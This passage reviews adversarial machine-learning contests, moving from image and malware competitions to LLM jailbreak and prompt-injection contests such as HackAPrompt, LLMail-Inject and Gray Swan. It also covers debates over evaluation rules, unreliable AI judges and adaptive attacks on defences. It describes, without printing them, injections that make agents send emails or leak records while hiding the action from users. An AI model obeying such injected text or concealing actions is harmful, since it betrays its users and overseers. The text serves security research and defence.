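At NIPS 2017 each defence faced 725,000 altered pictures, and nobody had to relabel any of them. At CVPR 2021 the winning entry fooled the classifier on about 3,900 pictures. With five raters per picture, that meant more than 19,000 votes on meaning and as many ratings of quality. The organisers saved money by using raters only in the final, which the rules limited to about 20 teams. Automated scores alone decided ten of the places, and experts chose the other ten from lower-ranked teams.

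Google's plan would have needed fewer judgements. A team submitting the maximum of ten attacks a day for 90 days would have generated at least 2,700 reviews, but the organisers could have avoided most of them by skipping pictures that hadn't fooled the defence.

A sandbox needs no raters, but it can make mistakes. In 2019 MRG Effitas spent about three weeks fixing a system that rejected working malware and accepted broken files. In 2020 a bug made the system accept every file submitted in the last five days, even those that crashed. CUJO AI had already declared Ryan Reeves the winner when the mistake was discovered, and the corrected results put Ceschin and Botacin first. Checking a norm takes only simple arithmetic, so this kind of error is much less likely in a norm-bounded contest.

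| Contest | Check on each attack | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | At least three people, unanimous (planned) | Warm-up only |
| CVPR 2021 | Five people per picture in the final | About 100 teams, 3,007 submissions |
| MLSEC 2019 | Sandbox | About 70 registered, 11 beat at least one detector |
| MLSEC 2020 | Sandbox | About 60 registered, 5 beat at least one detector |

### Uptake and comparability

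These figures don't show a general lack of interest. The CVPR contest drew about 100 active teams, not far short of NIPS 2017, where 145 attacks counted towards the defence scores. (Liu and colleagues give a total of 1,559 teams, which probably includes those that registered and submitted nothing.) It also shared a pool of $100,000 with a companion contest on attacking defended models, according to Su (2021), in *Call for Papers and Participation of challenges with $100K*. The malware contests were smaller, but entering them took more work. Only two teams submitted a valid detector in 2020, and CUJO AI considered itself lucky to get even those, since companies sell such systems. Mosquera, in *amsqr at MLSEC-2021*, describes an entry that came second in both malware tracks the following year as a personal challenge done in free time.

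Google's challenge never opened, so attackers and defenders can't have rejected it, and it isn't evidence that the critics' remedy failed. Its design was also unusually demanding. Brown and Olsson wrote that all known machine-learning techniques struggled at the task against an attacker, so the likely result was a series of broken defences. Because one error counted the same as a thousand, the contest couldn't have shown whether the tenth broken defence was better than the first. That problem comes from the all-or-nothing prize rather than the lack of a norm bound, since the CVPR contest had no bound and still gave graded scores.

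The contests led to some further research. Liu and colleagues developed an attack that alters a picture's style instead of its individual pixels, and Ceschin and colleagues released their dropper along with a website for testing altered malware. Chen and colleagues planned to turn the attacks they had collected into a benchmark. Unlike RobustBench, none of this work let researchers compare a new defence with one from several years earlier.

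MLSEC results are especially hard to compare because the organisers changed the detectors, the attackers' access and eventually the whole task. Keeping these fixed would have solved only part of the problem, because people had designed the attacks by hand for particular detectors. Ceschin and colleagues' own detector caught 88.91% of 594 altered files from the 2019 contest, but a few months later their new attack got all 50 programs past it. Old attacks are a weak test of a new defence, and experts must design new ones by hand, whereas AutoAttack computes a fresh attack for every model it tests.

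Exact rules for malware don't have to use an Lp norm, however. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, argue that such norms may have no practical meaning outside images and replace the usual formula with a more general one:

max L(h(x, δ), y; θ), subject to g(δ) ≤ ε

The function h alters the program x in ways that should leave it working, such as filling unused space in the file. The settings δ control the changes, and g measures their size, for example by counting the bytes changed or added. Software can rerun this attack on each new detector without using a sandbox at every step, because h is meant to preserve the program's function. That assumption isn't always safe. MRG Effitas found that adding sections, one of the changes Demetrio and colleagues include, disabled some of the malware in 2019.

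The approach makes malware detectors about as easy to compare as image classifiers, but only against the alterations someone has thought to include. Demetrio and colleagues list nothing equivalent to hiding an encoded program inside a dropper, so the attack that won in 2020 could still evade a detector that scores well on their test.

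## Language-model attack contests and the renewed call for exact rules

Researchers who attack large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have also had to work without a distance limit. Their contests have drawn many more people than the image and malware contests did. They have also revived the old argument, because some of the researchers who broke image defences now want the field to return to small, exact problems.

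The contests cover two kinds of attack. A jailbreak makes a model produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. A prompt injection puts instructions into text the model reads, to make it do something its developer or user doesn't want. The injection is indirect if the text comes from a source other than the user, such as an email an AI agent opens while working for its user.

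### Why a distance limit doesn't fit

Leo Schwinn and colleagues, in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the attacker's problem in a form that covers both pictures and text:

δ*(x) = max d_out(f(x), f(x̃)), over all x̃ in C(x)

Here f is the model, x is the original input, C(x) is the set of inputs the attacker may use in its place, and d_out measures how much the output changes. For an image classifier, C(x) is the set of all images within ε of x, and d_out is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. A computer can check both quickly, but researchers have trouble defining either for a language model.

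Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an attacker can't change one by 8/255. Researchers could count edits instead, much as L0 counts changed pixels, but Schwinn and colleagues note that edit distance doesn't capture meaning. Adding "not" can reverse a request's meaning, and a complete rewrite can preserve it.

Jailbreaks often have no original text to stay close to. The right label for a picture depends on what the picture shows, but a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the user typed. Rando and colleagues conclude that limiting how far a prompt can differ from some starting text has no meaningful role for jailbreaks. Yet without any limit, it is hard to say which attacks count. For example, someone can type out a harmful passage and ask the model to repeat it, which produces harmful text but reveals no new weakness.

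Researchers who study language models also lose a useful check on their tests. An attacker who can change an image without limit should always succeed, since they can replace the whole picture, so a failure means that something is wrong with the test. Automated attacks on language models can fail even when they may use any text, so a failure doesn't by itself show that the test is flawed.

*AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a software toolbox for this research, says that language models "lack a natural analog" to Lp budgets. The toolbox instead records the queries, time and computation that an attack uses, with separate measurements for finding a prompt and for sampling answers to it. These measurements make attacks easier to compare, but don't define which inputs a model has to withstand. Small programming details also affect attack results. Correcting errors in how existing tools handled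 tokens raised one attack's success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the same model weights, data and algorithm.

### Four contests

The HackAPrompt contest of 2023 avoided having to define harm by asking contestants to make a model print one exact phrase or reveal a hidden key. A computer could check the result, and nobody had to produce anything dangerous. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes the ten challenges, each of which gave a model an ordinary task, such as translating a sentence, and left a gap for the contestant's text. Contestants solved nine of them within days, but nobody solved the last, which accepted only emojis.

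HackAPrompt did limit size in one way, by deducting points for every token. In the organisers' example, a 500-token prompt that beat ChatGPT on a challenge of difficulty 3 earned 2 × 3 × (10,000 − 500) = 57,000 points, where the 2 is a bonus for attacking ChatGPT. The penalty reduced the score by 5%. Some teams wrote software to shorten their prompts, and prompts got shorter as the deadline approached, so contestants were again tuning their entries to the score.

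*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), which ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, set a more realistic task. Contestants sent an email to a simulated email assistant. In the harder levels, the assistant's search first had to find that email among others. The email then had to get past defences the organisers had described in advance and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. The organisers checked whether the assistant's action matched the required one exactly.

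In the first phase, about 3,000 of 371,000 submissions did all of this. Many more would have worked without the defences. About 19% of the submissions that a defence caught made the assistant try to send an email, compared with 4% of those that got through. Attackers seem to have faced a trade-off between evading detection and controlling the assistant.

Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack contests with cash prizes, held a larger contest in March and April 2025. Contestants had to make AI agents with simulated tools break a stated policy, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that all 22 models failed repeatedly on every type of violation tested. AI systems judged the entries first, and experts from the British and American government AI institutes heard appeals.

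Gray Swan's contest of late 2025 focused on indirect injection. The attacker controlled one fixed piece of the material an agent read (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent take a specific harmful action without any sign of it appearing in the agent's final reply to the user.

| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Share that succeeded | How organisers checked |
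|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, practice area | Over 2,800 in the contest | 560,161 | 7.7% | Exact phrase or key |
| LLMail-Inject, first phase | 621 | 370,724 | Under 1% | Exact action |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | About 3.4% | AI judges, with human appeals |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 | 3.2% | Mostly exact action plus an AI judge |

Each of these percentages depends on what the organisers counted, so they don't rank the contests by difficulty. HackAPrompt contestants tried out their prompts before formally entering them, which raised the success rate among entered prompts to 83.2%. Gray Swan's spring figure rises from 3.4% to 12.7% if it is calculated per user session instead of per attempt. In LLMail-Inject, 60% of the teams that tried the hardest level eventually got past a text classifier guarding one of the models, although very few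 of their emails worked.

In the image contests, the distance limit both restricted the attacker and let organisers reuse the original labels. HackAPrompt and LLMail-Inject checked for an exact outcome instead, so they needed neither those labels nor the human raters that the unrestricted image contest at CVPR 2021 relied on. LLMail-Inject and the later Gray Swan contest limited where attackers could write. An attacker who controlled one email or web page could write anything there but nothing elsewhere. This restriction is closer to a real attacker's position than a distance limit of 8/255, and it is just as easy to enforce.

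Some of the other rules were less realistic. Gray Swan's contestants saw the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, which a real attacker would have to find out. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

### The call for smaller problems

Rando and colleagues published their paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, under the title *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They argue that the field's new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those involving small perturbations.

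One of their examples is unlearning, which once meant making a model behave as though it had never trained on a given record. Researchers could state that goal precisely, and exact solutions exist. With language models, the goal is now to remove a whole subject, such as knowledge useful for making biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology. Nobody can say exactly which knowledge to remove and which to keep. Many of the most important models also belong to companies that update them without notice, so a researcher who repeats an experiment may be testing a different system.

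They defend formal sub-problems by arguing that if researchers can't make progress on those, there is little hope for the broader problem. This argument holds only if the narrow problem is part of the broad one. Defending against small perturbations isn't part of the broad problem when the attacker can't set every pixel. A complete system can also be safer than any one of its parts. In LLMail-Inject, combining all the defences cut the share of successful teams on the hardest level from 60% to 17%. After the organisers strengthened the defences for the second phase, nobody beat the full set when it protected GPT-4o-mini, the harder of the two models to attack.

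Schwinn and colleagues propose testing one narrow kind of output at a time, such as slurs, which software can detect far more easily than harm in general. They also object to benchmarks that combine unrelated failures in one score. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, even when a model's developers never tried to prevent it, so a low score may reflect a design choice rather than a weakness under attack.

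They also suggest training a model to withhold a key unless it receives a secret input. Researchers would then know that a successful attack exists, so if theirs failed, they would know it was too weak. They can't learn this from an ordinary test of a defended model. HackAPrompt's hidden keys were a rougher version of the idea. Planting a trigger this way would be a good way to improve attack algorithms, but an algorithm that finds a planted trigger may not be good at finding weaknesses that nobody planted.

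Schwinn and colleagues also want community leaderboards, yet they blame much of the past failure on a narrow focus on improving benchmark numbers. These positions are consistent if the main fault was that researchers evaluated their own work, a problem RobustBench largely corrected. A leaderboard for language models would probably reduce false claims in the same way but, like RobustBench, do little about the narrow focus.

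They acknowledge that simplified tests may widen the gap between academic work and real threats, and that people have found effective rewordings of harmful requests that automated attacks missed. They promise to revisit their arguments a year or more after publication and invite critics to join them.

Rando and colleagues also present the opposing view, that the problems look harder because researchers have finally taken on real security. Researchers could have invented a toy version, such as jailbreaks that add only a prefix of fixed length, but mostly chose not to. Critics of the image contests had wanted this focus on real security, and the contests since 2023 partly support them, since companies do sell agents that read emails from strangers. But researchers may still be unable to measure progress on a real problem.

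### Judges that guess

Measurements of attack success are least reliable when success means getting a model to produce harmful text. Human raters are expensive, so most researchers use a second language model to judge the answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), co-written by Schwinn, compared the verdicts of four such judges with 6,642 human labels. The labeled answers came from four open models under five kinds of attack.

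On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges often did little better than chance. A common measure of how well a judge separates the two groups gives 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. One judge scored between 0.48 and 0.64 on answers from the model Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the attack. Combining judges did not solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

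Errors like these don't affect all attacks equally. Researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of its answers, so an attack that generates more answers gets more chances of a false alarm. A judge that wrongly flags only one harmless answer in 1,000 will almost certainly flag at least one in 10,000. The study corrected for this with

corrected success rate = reported success rate × judge's precision

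where precision is the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate.

The finding is narrower than the title suggests. To save money, the team asked people to label only answers that another automated judge had flagged. This left out the plain refusals that any judge would get right, so accuracy across all answers would be higher. The paper also gives 1,437 answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 as 22%, which is the wrong way round, so it is unclear whether most of the flagged answers were harmful or harmless. The labels recorded whether the model complied, so instructions that would fail in practice still counted as harmful. But published success rates are based on flagged answers, so the finding is still good evidence that many of those rates are too high.

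The contests are less exposed to errors by AI judges. HackAPrompt and LLMail-Inject used no AI judge to score entries. In 39 of the 41 scenarios in Gray Swan's later contest, a program had to confirm the harmful action, so a judge could be wrong about whether the agent had hidden the action but couldn't count an action that never happened. The spring contest depended more on AI judges. Its appeals would mainly have recovered successes that the judges missed, since contestants have no reason to appeal points awarded by mistake.

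So far, Rando and colleagues' complaint about evaluation is well supported for jailbreaks but much less so for agents. They partly concede the difference, noting that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear and that some test environments can measure it precisely.

### People against programs

Image researchers had a common test in fixed attacks like AutoAttack, but for years language-model researchers had nothing comparable. One well-known gradient attack on language models uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to find 20 tokens, far more than PGD needs for an image. Both position papers cite evidence that people still found better attacks than programs did.

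In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using automated searches and a contest with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants succeeded every time. The comparison favours the participants, because it counts a success for the whole group if any one of them found an attack. Even so, the results meant that a defence could survive the best available program and remain easy to break.

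By July 2026 this was out of date for at least one important task. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained with about as much computation as some of its largest runs of reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. GPT-Red found working attacks in more scenarios from Gray Swan's late 2025 contest than the human contestants had, although those scenarios differed from the ones in its training. GPT-5.5, a general model without this special training, roughly matched the contestants when it had to produce a single attack.

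Defenders can now search automatically for strong attacks on agents, which removes part of the case that the new problems are harder to solve. GPT-Red also supports the case for exact rules. It could change only one tool response or a small set of unprivileged files, and it could send the target only a limited number of queries. Automatic checks gave it no reward for an attack that broke the rules. None of these rules involved a distance. OpenAI could train the attacker on a very large scale because software could usually decide which attacks were allowed and which had worked. A public leaderboard would still need an attacker of similar strength that outside researchers could run.

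### Methods carried over from images

The most successful import from image research is the practice of testing each defence with attacks adapted to it. Nasr and colleagues did this for twelve recent defences, using large amounts of computation. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. The results closely match those for the image defences broken in 2018 and 2020, and several of the same researchers took part.

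Attack success rates against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, varied widely with the test. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded 2% of the time, while an adaptive search on the same benchmark succeeded 96% of the time. Old emails from LLMail-Inject, which were not written with this model in mind, succeeded 32% of the time.

Detectors failed too, as they had with images. Nasr and colleagues tried four prompt-injection detectors and got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. They still considered detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

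Adversarial training on images worked only when the defender computed new attacks throughout training. Nasr and colleagues found that language-model defences trained on a fixed collection of attacks gave almost no protection against adaptive ones. OpenAI's method is closer to that of Mądry and colleagues. It trains GPT-Red and a group of defending models at the same time, so the attacks get harder as the defenders improve. Defenders earn rewards for both resisting the attack and completing their original task, which discourages them from refusing to do anything.

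Other researchers have returned to norm bounds, applying them inside the model. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, which can change by small amounts, as pixel values can. A defender can therefore use PGD to find a damaging change to the internal numbers whose norm stays within a fixed limit, and train the model to behave well despite it. Searching this way is much faster than searching through text.

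Training a model against changes to its internal numbers also brings back the question of whether robustness to small changes carries over to attacks made with text. Chatbot users can't set those numbers directly, and Schwinn and colleagues accept that attacks that do so are mainly a tool for developers. Rando and colleagues add that this kind of training gives no formal guarantee about the text a model will face. Circuit Breakers, a related defence, acts on the model's internal representations of harmful content. Nasr and colleagues broke it on every request in their test. They attacked it with text, so the test was a fair measure of the protection users would get, though one broken defence doesn't rule out the whole approach.

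### Whether newer models are harder to attack

Some newer models resist more attacks than their predecessors, although Rando and colleagues claim in their title that there has been no progress. After the late 2025 contest, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks, which worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison favours the newer model, because contestants had designed some of those attacks against the older one and none against the newer. Abdelnabi and colleagues made a fairer comparison by replaying their contest's emails on models that nobody had attacked in the contest. The emails worked 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and about 23% on GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning.

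Replayed attacks can't show how a model would do against an attacker who adapts to it. GPT-Red adapts, and it found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. Wallace and colleagues used it to train GPT-5.6, which they call OpenAI's most robust model yet against prompt injection. A model can defend more easily against the attacker it trained with than against a new one, so results on other attacks are better evidence of robustness. The team reports strong results across a broad set of tests but says robustness is far from solved.

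In the spring 2025 contest, Zou and colleagues found little consistent relationship between a model's robustness and its size, ability or release date. In the later contest, the correlation between general ability and attack success was −0.31, which could easily be chance with 13 models. The developer mattered more. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, both advanced 2025 models.

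Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they argue that security depends on the worst case, and that a low success rate per attempt gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 tries. Real attempts aren't independent, but in the late 2025 contest the number of successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. Contestants eventually succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

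More recent models have the same weakness. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models with automated jailbreaks, using 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most attacks, but each produced at least hundreds of harmful answers. An answer counted only if at least four of five AI judges, from five different companies, agreed that it was harmful. That is stricter than using one judge, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives reason to doubt that agreement among judges is enough. The three models can't be ranked by their totals, because Fable 5.1 faced only two of the four attack families.

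These results support a more modest claim than the title of Rando and colleagues' paper. Some models have become harder to attack, at least with attacks researchers have already collected, but none has become secure. It is difficult to say how much harder, because nothing has stayed fixed as the CIFAR-10 leaderboard did between 2020 and 2026. Gray Swan plans to repeat its contest every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models, which will keep the attacks current but make rounds hard to compare. Entering a few older models in every round would give researchers a common reference, if the companies kept those models available.
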